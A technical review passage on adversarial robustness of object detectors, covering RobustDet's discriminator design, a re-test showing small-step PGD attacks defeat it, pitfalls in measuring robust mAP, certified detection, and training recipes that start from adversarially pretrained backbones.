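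The learned parameters also mattered more than the statistics in other work. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), classifiers with separate scales and shifts but shared statistics were as robust as those with AdvProp's full split. In the table above, separating either part is nearly enough at ε = 8, but at ε = 16, separate scales and shifts gave 23.4% under AutoAttack and separate statistics only 10.6%. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) splits normalization between simple and complex image augmentations instead of between clean and attacked images. In that paper, separating either part worked, and separating both worked best.

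Zhang and colleagues propose that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, more than two kinds of data. On this account, separate parameters help because the tasks need different weights, so the auxiliary set can be useful in training even if attacked images are statistically very similar to clean ones. The account gives no reason to expect that a network can sort clean images from attacked ones at test time.

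### How RobustDet works

RobustDet is an SSD with a VGG-16 backbone and no batch normalization. It addresses the trade-off by using three components to set its weights separately for each image.

The first is a discriminator $D$, a small network that examines the image before detection and outputs $M$ probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. These determine the weights of the "adversarially-aware" convolutions, the layers that compute features by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across their input. Each such layer stores $M$ kernels $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and applies the mixture

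$$\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(x)\,\theta_i.$$

If the discriminator gives clean images the probabilities (0.98, 0.02) and attacked images (0.02, 0.98), the network uses almost only the first kernel on clean images and almost only the second on attacked ones.

Dong and colleagues train the discriminator on triplets, each with an anchor image $x^a$, an image $x^p$ of the same kind (clean or attacked) and an image $x^n$ of the opposite kind. The loss for one triplet is

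$$\big[\mathrm{JS}(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^p)) - \mathrm{JS}(D(x^a)\,\|\,D(x^n)) + 0.6\big]_+,$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss disappears only when the opposite kind is farther away than the same kind by at least 0.6. With natural logarithms, JS can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, so this is a demanding margin. With two kernels, the discriminator would have to assign slightly more than 98% to one kernel for clean images and to the other for attacked ones.

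The last component, feature reconstruction, encourages the backbone to produce similar features for an image and its attacked version. Partway through the backbone, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and draws a random sample from that distribution. A decoder is trained to rebuild the clean image from the sample, even if the input was attacked, and the squared error is added to the training loss. Another loss term stops the predicted distributions from collapsing to zero. At test time the detector uses the predicted means.

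### RobustDet's reported scores

Dong and colleagues trained with 20-step PGD at ε = 8. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The MTD and CWAT scores come from the earlier papers or from tests of their detectors.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-wise attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| VOC | MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
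| VOC | CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 50.3 |
| VOC | RobustDet, no reconstruction | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| VOC | RobustDet, with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| COCO | Ordinary SSD | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| COCO | RobustDet, no reconstruction | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| COCO | RobustDet, with reconstruction | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

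On these figures, RobustDet nearly avoids the trade-off on VOC, losing 2 or 3 points on clean images while MTD and CWAT lose more than 25. Reconstruction helps on VOC but hurts on COCO, which Dong and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's limited capacity for COCO's many categories. Removing the triplet loss lowers the VOC score under the classification attack from 41.5% to 37.3% but hardly changes the score under the regression attack.

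The paper also reports that RobustDet's gradients from clean and attacked images are almost orthogonal, and takes this as evidence that the network has resolved the conflict. The architecture would produce this result almost automatically. Treat the discriminator's output as fixed, and let $h$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed kernel. The gradient for stored kernel $i$ is then $\pi_i h$, so across all $M$ kernels the dot product between a clean image's gradient and an attacked image's gradient is

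$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i^{\text{clean}}\,\pi_i^{\text{adv}}\Big)\;h_{\text{clean}}\cdot h_{\text{adv}}.$$

When the probabilities are (0.98, 0.02) for one image and (0.02, 0.98) for the other, the factor in front is 0.04, compared with 0.96 for two images of the same kind. The gradients look unrelated because they go to different kernels, and this would happen whether or not either kernel is robust.

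### Making an attacked image look clean

With this separation, the kernel for clean images receives only 2% of the gradient from attacked images, so it learns little about resisting attacks. The more decisively the discriminator sorts the training images, the less protected the clean kernel is. If an attacker gets an altered image classified as clean, the network processes it with weights much like those of an ordinary SSD, so any extra protection must come from the shared layers and the reconstruction training.

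An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could aim for this directly by maximising

$$L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(D(x+\delta)\,\|\,D(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the disguise gets. The two goals might conflict, since an image that does the most damage may also be the easiest to recognise. But the attacker doesn't need the most damaging image. Zhang and Wang's undefended detector fell to about 4% at ε = 2, so an attacker with a budget of 8 has plenty left for fooling the discriminator.

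Dong and colleagues write that the discriminator "may also be attacked" and that wrong weights would be disastrous, so they added the triplet loss. RobustDet withstood attacks with 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps in their tests, but when Li and colleagues attacked the released model at the same budget with smaller steps, its score under the classification attack fell to 0.7%. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still cites the original result that RobustDet is more accurate than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

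Mixture-of-experts classifiers, in which a router selects the parts of the network that process each image, have a similar weakness. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found that routers remained fragile under plain adversarial training, and that attacks changed their choices more than in networks trained with the paper's own method.

### Later designs

Split-path detectors since RobustDet have mostly refined how the network judges whether an image has been attacked. AIAD, which the survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes, estimates the attack's intensity instead of classifying the image as clean or attacked, so the detector can adapt to attacks with different numbers of steps. This should help with weak attacks that a two-way discriminator would miss, though an attacker could still try to make a strong attack look weak.

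*AdROD* uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network, to defend detectors in self-driving cars against patch-like attacks. One version selects its response based on uncertainty, measured as disagreement among several detectors. The paper tests this version with an attack on the selection rule. The attack hides the object and also suppresses differences in objectness across a set of substitute detectors, so that their agreement makes the image look safe. RobustDet needed a similar test of its discriminator.

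Some classifiers do not sort images into clean and attacked. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) linearly combines the outputs of a standard model and a robust one, and trains the two together. Zhang and colleagues kept one network with one normalization set and added a penalty for differences between its outputs on a clean image and the attacked version. At ε = 16, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%, about the same as with two normalization sets, and clean accuracy was 68.9% instead of 61.8%. A version of this penalty for detectors would have to compare boxes as well as class scores.

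## How robust accuracy is measured, and what stronger attacks revealed

At ε = 8 on the PASCAL VOC test images, RobustDet had a robust mAP of 41.5% under the classification attack that Dong and colleagues used, but only 0.7% when Li and colleagues repeated the attack with smaller steps. Both numbers can be right, because robust mAP depends on the attack as well as the detector.

### One detector under one attack

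Robust mAP is the mAP a detector reaches after a stated attack has altered every test image. If the test images are $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the attack $A$ turns each $x_i$ into $A(x_i)$, it is $\mathrm{mAP}(A(x_1),\dots,A(x_n))$. Anyone who relies on the detector would rather know the lowest score that any permitted changes could cause, and that can only be lower:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{mAP}(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)\ \le\ \mathrm{mAP}(A(x_1),\dots,A(x_n)).$$

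Robust mAP is always an upper estimate. A weak attack raises it just as a good defence does, and readers need the details of the attack to tell which caused a high score. Papers on detectors use quite different attack settings, even when they all use PGD.

| Work | Test images | Budget | Steps | Loss attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | VOC, COCO | 8 | 10 | classification, regression or class-wise |
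| Dong and colleagues | VOC, COCO | 8 | 20 | classification, regression or class-wise |
| Li and colleagues | VOC | 8 | 20 | classification, regression or class-wise |
| Li and colleagues | COCO | 4 | 20 | classification, regression or class-wise |
| *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* | BDD100k (driving scenes) | 16 | 40 | sum of both |
| *LipSSD* | VOC, KITTI and others | limit on overall size | 40 | classification or regression |

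A paper also has to report the step size, the image resolution and the IoU threshold. Li and colleagues attacked SSD at 300 × 300 pixels and Faster R-CNN at 1000 × 600, so the attacker could change 270,000 values per image for SSD and 1.8 million for Faster R-CNN. The threshold matters most for regression attacks, which can leave a detector with a respectable AP50 but a poor AP75.

What an attack budget allows depends on how it is measured. *LipSSD* limits the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and one of its examples uses a budget of 2. The usual per-pixel rule with ε = 8 allows an attacker to change every value of a 300 × 300 colour image by 8/255. Measured *LipSSD*'s way, that change has a size of $\sqrt{270{,}000}\times 8/255$, or about 16. But a budget of 2 also allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white, which the per-pixel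 rule forbids, so neither rule is stricter in every case.

An attack budget can also be too large to show which models are more robust. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that attacks at ε = 8 made almost every segmentation network it tested fail completely. The benchmark includes the norm, budget and number of steps in the name of its robustness score, which makes results easier to compare. However, the name omits the step size, which was the setting responsible for RobustDet's failure.

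### Why the worst attack can't be chosen image by image

Testers of classifiers usually run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. If $c_{ik}$ is 1 when the classifier labels image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 otherwise, the robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k c_{ik}.$$

When several attacks are used, an image can be counted as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Accuracy measured this way can be much lower than under any single attack. For example, if two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% under the two together.

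Average precision can't be split into a separate score for each image, because it is computed from a single list of the detections in all the images, ranked by confidence. A false detection in one image lowers the precision at every correct detection ranked below it, including those in other images. How much an attack on one image lowers average precision therefore depends on how confident the detector is in its detections in the other images.

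Suppose a test set has two photographs, each showing one dog. Attack A on the first photograph makes the detector report a false dog with confidence 0.50 and the real dog with confidence 0.40. Attack B, on the same photograph, leaves the real dog's confidence at 0.90 but adds three false dogs, each at 0.80. In the second photograph, the detector reports only the real dog.

| Attack on the first photograph | AP, first photograph alone | AP, both photographs, second dog at 0.70 | AP, both photographs, second dog at 0.95 |
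|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

On the first photograph alone, attack B seems harmless because its false dogs rank below the real one. With both photographs, B is the more damaging attack if the real dog in the second photograph has a confidence of 0.70, because the three false dogs then rank above it. If that confidence is 0.95, B is again the less damaging attack. To find the true worst case, a tester would have to try every combination of attacks across the dataset. With three attacks and the 4,952 images of the VOC test set, there are $3^{4952}$ combinations.

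Testers run each attack on the whole dataset and report the scores separately or take the lowest. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* takes the lower mAP of two attacks, PGD and BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start. Scoring each attack over the whole dataset misses cases where different attacks work on different images, so it probably overestimates detectors' robustness more than the usual test overestimates classifiers'. Testers could instead pick, for each image, the attack that raises the detection loss most. The result would still be a valid upper estimate of robust accuracy, since every altered image stays within the budget. But it might not be lower than the score under the strongest single attack, because a higher loss doesn't guarantee a lower average precision.

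### The re-test

Li and colleagues re-tested MTD, CWAT and RobustDet in a paper published in 2023 and revised in 2025. They write that the earlier papers used only FGSM and PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget, ε. They tried steps of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found that ε/4 was the most damaging.

This is because, with ε = 8 and steps of 8, a PGD attack that starts from the original image can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or 8, unless it reaches an end of the 0 to 255 scale. Each step covers at least half the permitted range, but the gradient is only accurate near the point where PGD computed it. Steps of 2 allow nine possible changes to each value and let the attack correct its direction along the way.

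Li and colleagues tested RobustDet by attacking the weights that Dong and colleagues had released. They trained the other detectors themselves, starting from detectors already trained on clean VOC images. The backbones of those detectors had also been pretrained only on clean images, and starting from a robust backbone gives much better results. The table shows AP50 at ε = 8 after 20 attack steps of size ε/4.

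| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Clean images | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| | Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| | RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Clean images | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
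| | Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

MTD and CWAT do no better than plain adversarial training. On either detector, the three methods are within 1.5 points of each other under every attack, and their order varies. Even under the class-wise attack, which CWAT trains against, it is only 0.1 points ahead of plain adversarial training on SSD and is a point behind on Faster R-CNN.

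RobustDet scores slightly below the undefended SSD in every column, so it doesn't avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as it had appeared to. It keeps its clean accuracy but has no robustness, like an ordinary detector.

### How small steps got past RobustDet

RobustDet runs each image through a discriminator, which determines how to mix the kernels for clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse in robust accuracy to this discriminator, which detects only large perturbations and misses attacks made through several small updates.

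An attack with a step size of 8 moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget in its first step. The discriminator has learned to recognise such images, so the network switches to its robust kernels, and the attack follows their gradient from then on. To get back to the clean kernels, the attack would have to make the image look clean again while moving almost every value by 8 at each step.

With a step size of 2, the first step changes the image by much less than the budget allows. If the discriminator classifies this image as clean, the network keeps using kernels that have barely been trained on attacked images. The attack is then close to one on an ordinary SSD, which a budget of 2 is enough to defeat. The remaining steps can increase the damage without being detected, because Li and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole detector, including the discriminator. Switching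 to the robust kernels would lower the loss, so the gradient steers the attack away from images that would trigger the switch.

RobustDet scored almost the same as the undefended SSD, which supports this account. If the discriminator had recognised a fair share of the attacked images, the robust kernels should have kept the score well above 0.7%.

Dong and colleagues also ran DAG for 150 steps, and RobustDet's score of 52.0% fits this explanation less well. The original DAG changes no pixel value by more than 0.5 per step, so the discriminator should have failed to detect it too. Their version may have taken larger steps. They say they followed the settings of Zhang and Wang, who modified all of their attacks to use only the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel by the full step.

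Dong and colleagues checked that RobustDet remained robust as the number of attack steps rose from 1 to 20. Zhang and Wang had run the same check on their detectors, whose scores also stayed fairly stable. Stable scores are weak evidence of robustness when every step is as large as the perturbation budget, because an attack that keeps overshooting gains little from extra steps. Varying the step size as well would have taken little extra effort and would have exposed the problem.

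### How far to trust the re-test

Li and colleagues attacked RobustDet's released weights, changing only the step size, and their success is enough to show that the detector is vulnerable. However, they tested only one version on one dataset. The clean score of 75.4% matches the version without feature reconstruction. They did not re-test the other version or the COCO detectors, but these use the same kind of discriminator, so they probably share the weakness.

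The evidence against MTD and CWAT is less direct. The table below compares scores from the re-test on SSD with those in the original papers. The original score for plain adversarial training comes from Zhang and Wang.

| Training | Clean, original | Clean, re-test | Classification attack, original | Classification attack, re-test | Regression attack, original | Regression attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
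| Plain adversarial training | 38.7 | 54.8 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 27.2 | 37.7 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 55.3 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 54.2 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.7 | 45.2 | 3.9 |

Li and colleagues write that earlier work gave "a false sense of security". That description fits RobustDet and perhaps MTD, but CWAT's score falls by only 1.4 points under the classification attack and rises under the regression attack. A stronger attack can't raise an unchanged detector's score, so the increase must come from better training. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li and colleagues started with detectors that could already find objects.

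Plain adversarial training gained most from this change. It scored 16 points higher on clean images and also improved under both attacks. Much of MTD's original lead may therefore have come from a poorly trained baseline. MTD's score under the classification attack fell by 9.5 points, but smaller steps may explain only a minor part of that drop. Chen and colleagues had already measured 22.1% with their re-implementation of MTD, 7 points below the original figure, before anyone used smaller steps. Separating the effects of training and attack would require attacking the same MTD weights with both step sizes.

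There is also some doubt about whether the re-test used MTD as its inventors defined it. According to Li and colleagues, MTD creates its training images by maximising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{\ell^{\,k}_{\text{cls}},\ \ell^{\,k}_{\text{reg}}\},$$

where $\ell^{\,k}_{\text{cls}}$ and $\ell^{\,k}_{\text{reg}}$ are the two losses for object $k$. Suppose a dog has a classification loss of 0.5 and a regression loss of 0.8, and a person beside it has 1.2 and 0.3. The attack then displaces the dog's box and corrupts the person's class in the same image. Zhang and Wang's algorithm never does this, because each of its two candidate images attacks the same loss for every object.

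The per-object version brings back the conflict MTD was meant to avoid, because the dog's box gradient and the person's class gradient can push shared pixels in different directions. It also compares two losses on different scales, so if classification losses are usually larger, it becomes little more than a classification attack. The formula may only be a loose summary of what Li and colleagues ran. If they did train with it, their result is weaker evidence about the original MTD. The evidence on MTD is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it beat uncapped training on the summed loss by 4.8 points under the classification attack, but no test with the smaller steps has shown an advantage.

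The scores of about 20% are also upper estimates. Li and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive because the gradient passes through the entire detector, but the attacks maximise three fixed losses with a fixed step size. None of them directly targets average precision or non-maximum suppression. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. A fixed-step attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Ghamizi and colleagues' depth network, for example, looked robust under PGD but not under Auto-PGD.

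One point in favour of the re-test is that its attack is clearly stronger than some that researchers had relied on. Li and colleagues also tried it on an undefended network for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. It reduced the network's quality score to 1.5%, compared with 12.3% under an earlier attack.

### Certified detection

An attack gives an upper bound on a detector's worst-case performance, while a certificate guarantees a lower bound for every attack within the budget. Chiang, Curry and colleagues introduced a certificate for detectors in *Detection as Regression* (2020), using median smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy, and takes the median of each box coordinate.

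The median can't move far under a small attack. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the change to the image has overall size at most $r$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the coordinates found around the original image:

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $r=\sigma$ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If even the worst box between them overlaps the object by enough, no attack of that size can displace it too far. At $r=3\sigma$ they are the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles, and the guarantee is nearly empty.

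This explains why certificates cover only small changes. On a 300 × 300 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation at ε = 8 can have an overall size of 16. To keep $r=\sigma$, the noise would need a standard deviation 16 times the pixel range, which would make the image unrecognizable. Li and colleagues note that certified methods for detectors so far work only with very small perturbations. *LipSSD* limits how much its network's outputs can change when the input changes. Such a limit can provide a guarantee in classifiers, but *LipSSD* offers none for detection. Box matching, box regression and non-maximum suppression make it difficult to turn a limit on the network's outputs into a limit on the final detections.

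The true robustness of these detectors at ε = 8 is unknown, because the measured estimates of about 20% are only upper estimates and certified lower limits exist only for tiny changes.

### Benchmarks since the re-test

Classifiers have RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. The closest equivalent for detectors is *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which tests 61 detectors, mostly undefended, on two datasets. It limits attacks to 20 steps and uses none designed for detectors, since many of those would need changes for each architecture. The paper argues that this is enough to compare models, even if the absolute scores are too high. RobustDet is a counterexample, since changing only the step size moved it from well above the undefended SSD to slightly below it. The argument is more likely to hold for ordinary detectors, which have no mechanism that responds to the attack. *SemSegBench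 & DetecBench* acknowledges that general attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection, and leaves dedicated attacks to future work.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 adversarial patch attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They too found that attacks designed around a defence could overcome most of its protection.

Some recent work checks more carefully whether a defence merely hides its gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026) attacks a spiking detector, whose units exchange discrete pulses, with up to 100 steps of Auto-PGD and compares the results with those of perturbations transferred from other networks. If a defence only hides its gradients, transferred perturbations usually do more damage than direct attacks, but here they had almost no effect. The full AutoAttack collection remains untested on this detector. Testing transferred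 perturbations might also have revealed RobustDet's weakness, because a perturbation made with small steps on an ordinary SSD could well have passed its discriminator.

RobustDet has kept its reputation despite the re-test. The 2024 survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* groups it with MTD and CWAT as methods that show some robustness on VOC and less on COCO, although RobustDet has almost no robustness on VOC against attacks with smaller steps. In July 2026, *LipSSD* still presented it as a design that reduces the conflict between clean and adversarial features during training.

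## Starting from a backbone trained on adversarial images

In the re-test, detectors trained with MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training all scored about 20% under the classification attack. Their backbones had all been pre-trained on clean images. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with a backbone that had already learned to classify attacked images. On PASCAL VOC at ε = 8, Faster R-CNN's score under the classification attack rose from 19.0% to 32.2%, and its clean score rose from 58.5% to 69.7%. No change to the detection loss had raised the score under this attack nearly as much.

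Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the amount of data. Adversarial training needs far more images than ordinary training, and detection datasets are small. A detector that starts from a clean backbone has to learn all its robustness from VOC's 16,551 training images, whereas ImageNet has more than a million.

### The recipe

The recipe changes neither the detector's architecture nor its loss. It has two stages:

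1. Initialise the backbone with the weights of a classifier adversarially trained on ImageNet.
2. Train the whole detector adversarially on the detection dataset with the AdamW optimiser, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone.

For the first stage, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). That paper had already used robust backbones in detectors, but to improve accuracy on clean images.

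The backbone trains at a lower learning rate to preserve its robustness. The head starts without this robustness, so it trains at the normal rate. Li and colleagues chose AdamW because modern detectors such as DETR use it, although researchers working on classifiers tend to recommend plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum for adversarial training.

### "Free" adversarial training

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs ten backward passes to attack each batch and one more to update the weights. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) avoids most of this work. A backward pass computes gradients layer by layer, from the loss back to the first layer, and continuing as far as the pixels costs little extra. One pass can therefore give both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the attack. For detectors, the method works as follows:

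1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of images and compute the detection loss.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights, and update the perturbation by
$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta))\big).$$
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ updates, then move to the next batch and keep $\delta$.

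As *Fast is better than free* (2020) explains, the trainer also divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total number of updates stays the same. Li and colleagues use $m=4$, so a 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes through the dataset, with four updates on each batch.

Detectors trained this way withstand small-step attacks about as well as detectors trained with ten small PGD steps, although the attack used in training looks weak. The first update on a batch uses a perturbation made for the previous batch's images, and the fourth uses one that has had only three steps on the current images. Each step is also as large as the whole budget, the setting that made earlier evaluations unreliable. The table gives AP50 on VOC for Faster R-CNN with the robust backbone.

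| Training attack | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m=2$ | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Free, $m=6$ | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 |
| PGD, ten steps | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 |

Raising $m$ gives the attack more steps on each batch but leaves fewer passes through the data, only four at $m=6$. *Adversarial Training for Free!* says that repeating each batch can hurt generalization. In its CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 33.9% at $m=2$ to 46.8% at $m=8$, then fell to 46.3% at $m=10$. Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 83.9% over the same range. The method is still used for classifiers, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

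### What each part of the recipe contributes

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on VOC with different starting backbones, optimisers and backbone learning rates. All runs below used plain adversarial training on the same 24-epoch schedule. A "clean detector" backbone comes from a Faster R-CNN already trained on clean VOC images, as in the re-test.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack |
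|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| Clean classifier | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 | 36.2 |
| Clean detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Clean detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 | 39.1 |
| Robust classifier | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Robust classifier | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Robust classifier | SGD | zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 | 47.6 |
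| Robust classifier | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Robust classifier | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Robust classifier | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |

The frozen backbones are the best evidence for the claim. Their weights come entirely from ImageNet, and only the rest of the detector is trained on VOC. With AdamW, such a detector reaches 30.0% under the classification attack, 11 points above the re-test's detector, whose parts were all trained on attacked VOC images. Robustness learned by classifying single objects evidently carries over to detecting several objects in a scene.

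With SGD at the full learning rate, replacing the clean detector's backbone with the robust one accounts for 10.0 of the recipe's 13.2-point gain under the classification attack. With AdamW at the full rate, the same change adds only 1.2 points, so a robust backbone can lose almost all its advantage even while the detector trains on attacked images. A likely reason is that AdamW rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still move by roughly the learning rate, whereas SGD would barely change them.

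Reducing the learning rate matters more than the exact size of the reduction. Between a hundredth and a tenth of the usual rate, the score under the classification attack stays between 30.8% and 32.2%, but at a fifth it drops to 28.5%. The ablation has no run with a clean backbone at a tenth of the usual rate, so it doesn't fully separate the effects of backbone and learning rate. Such a run would probably do badly, because a clean backbone has to change a great deal to become robust.

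Longer training doesn't make up for starting from a clean backbone. When Li and colleagues trained from a clean backbone for ten times as long, robustness levelled off well below that of the recipe, which starts from a backbone trained on adversarial images. Doubling the recipe's schedule raised the score on clean images to 70.1% but lowered the score under the classification attack to 31.2%, although the paper describes the result as a modest gain.

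### Changing the detection loss

Li and colleagues also applied the recipe to MTD and CWAT. The table shows AP50 on VOC at ε = 8, with the re-test's scores for comparison.

| Detector | Training | Classification attack, clean backbone | Classification attack, recipe | Regression attack, clean backbone | Regression attack, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Plain | 20.7 | 25.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
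| SSD | MTD | 19.6 | 25.1 | 38.1 | 44.5 |
| SSD | CWAT | 21.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 44.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Plain | 19.0 | 32.2 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 18.2 | 30.8 | 39.7 | 51.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 19.1 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 51.7 |

Under the classification attack, the recipe adds about 13 points on Faster R-CNN with any of the three losses, and between 4.5 and 6.7 points on SSD. The final scores of the three losses differ by at most 1.4 points on Faster R-CNN, but on SSD CWAT leads by 2.5 points. This is the only sign in these results that the choice of loss may still matter. It could be noise, because the lead doesn't appear on Faster R-CNN, and on SSD it shrinks to 1.0 point under the class-wise attack and 0.1 under the regression attack.

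Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Faster R-CNN to its higher input resolution. Training length may also contribute, because SSD trained for 240 epochs instead of 24, which gave its backbone more time to drift from its robust starting weights.

These results cover three methods that combine the same two losses in different ways, and all three attack both the class scores and the boxes in some form. The results therefore don't show that the choice of training attack never matters.

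### Why the backbone might matter more

Li and colleagues suggest that a small change to the pixels grows as it passes through the layers. The head still receives usable features if the backbone keeps the change small, but adversarial training of the head becomes much harder if the backbone amplifies the change.

The growth of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation. Suppose layer $i$ can multiply a disturbance by at most $a_i$. The disturbance after all the layers is then at most

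$$\varepsilon\, a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n,$$

and halving any one factor halves this limit, whether the layer comes early or late. The early layers have a special role for another reason, which is that later layers can only work with what they receive. If an attack gives a dog the features of a bus, no later layer can tell that the image showed a dog.

In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about equal numbers of parameters. They adversarially trained one half and froze the other, which had learned only from clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 4, training the early half gave 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.6% accuracy under PGD attack, while training the later half gave 76.2% and 9.9%. This supports the idea that early layers matter more, but both halves would be part of a detector's backbone, so the test doesn't compare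 a backbone with a head.

### Whether pre-training gains survive fine-tuning

Two years before Li and colleagues' paper, Chen, Xie and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in their Det-AdvProp paper. They built EfficientDet detectors on three kinds of ImageNet backbone: an ordinary one, one trained with AdvProp, and one trained with Noisy Student, which uses extra data and noise. For the backbone of the larger detector, AdvProp had raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered the error on corrupted images by 6.1 points. But after up to 300 epochs of ordinary training on COCO, the detectors with AdvProp or Noisy Student backbones did about as well as those with ordinary backbones, and sometimes worse, on both COCO and the corrupted images of COCO-C.

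The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Chen, Xie and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images in detector training | clean | attacked |
| Length of detector training | up to 300 epochs | 24 epochs for Faster R-CNN |
| Protection of the backbone | none described | a tenth of the learning rate |
| Robustness measured | natural corruption | adversarial attacks |

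The AdvProp backbone probably had little adversarial robustness to pass on, because classifiers that use the clean normalization set have almost no robustness to attacks. The advantage that faded was its greater accuracy and resistance to natural corruption.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, also studied natural corruption, but they compared freezing the backbone with training the whole network. With a frozen backbone, an ordinary ResNet-50 detector lost 36% of its COCO AP under image noise, while one whose backbone had been trained on heavily augmented images lost 16%. When the whole network was trained, the augmented backbone kept some of its advantage, but a Swin Transformer with no special robustness training did better. In another test, lower learning rates reduced the relative loss under corruption but also lowered clean accuracy.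 Li and colleagues avoided that drop in clean accuracy, perhaps because they lowered the learning rate only for the backbone and trained the head at the full rate.

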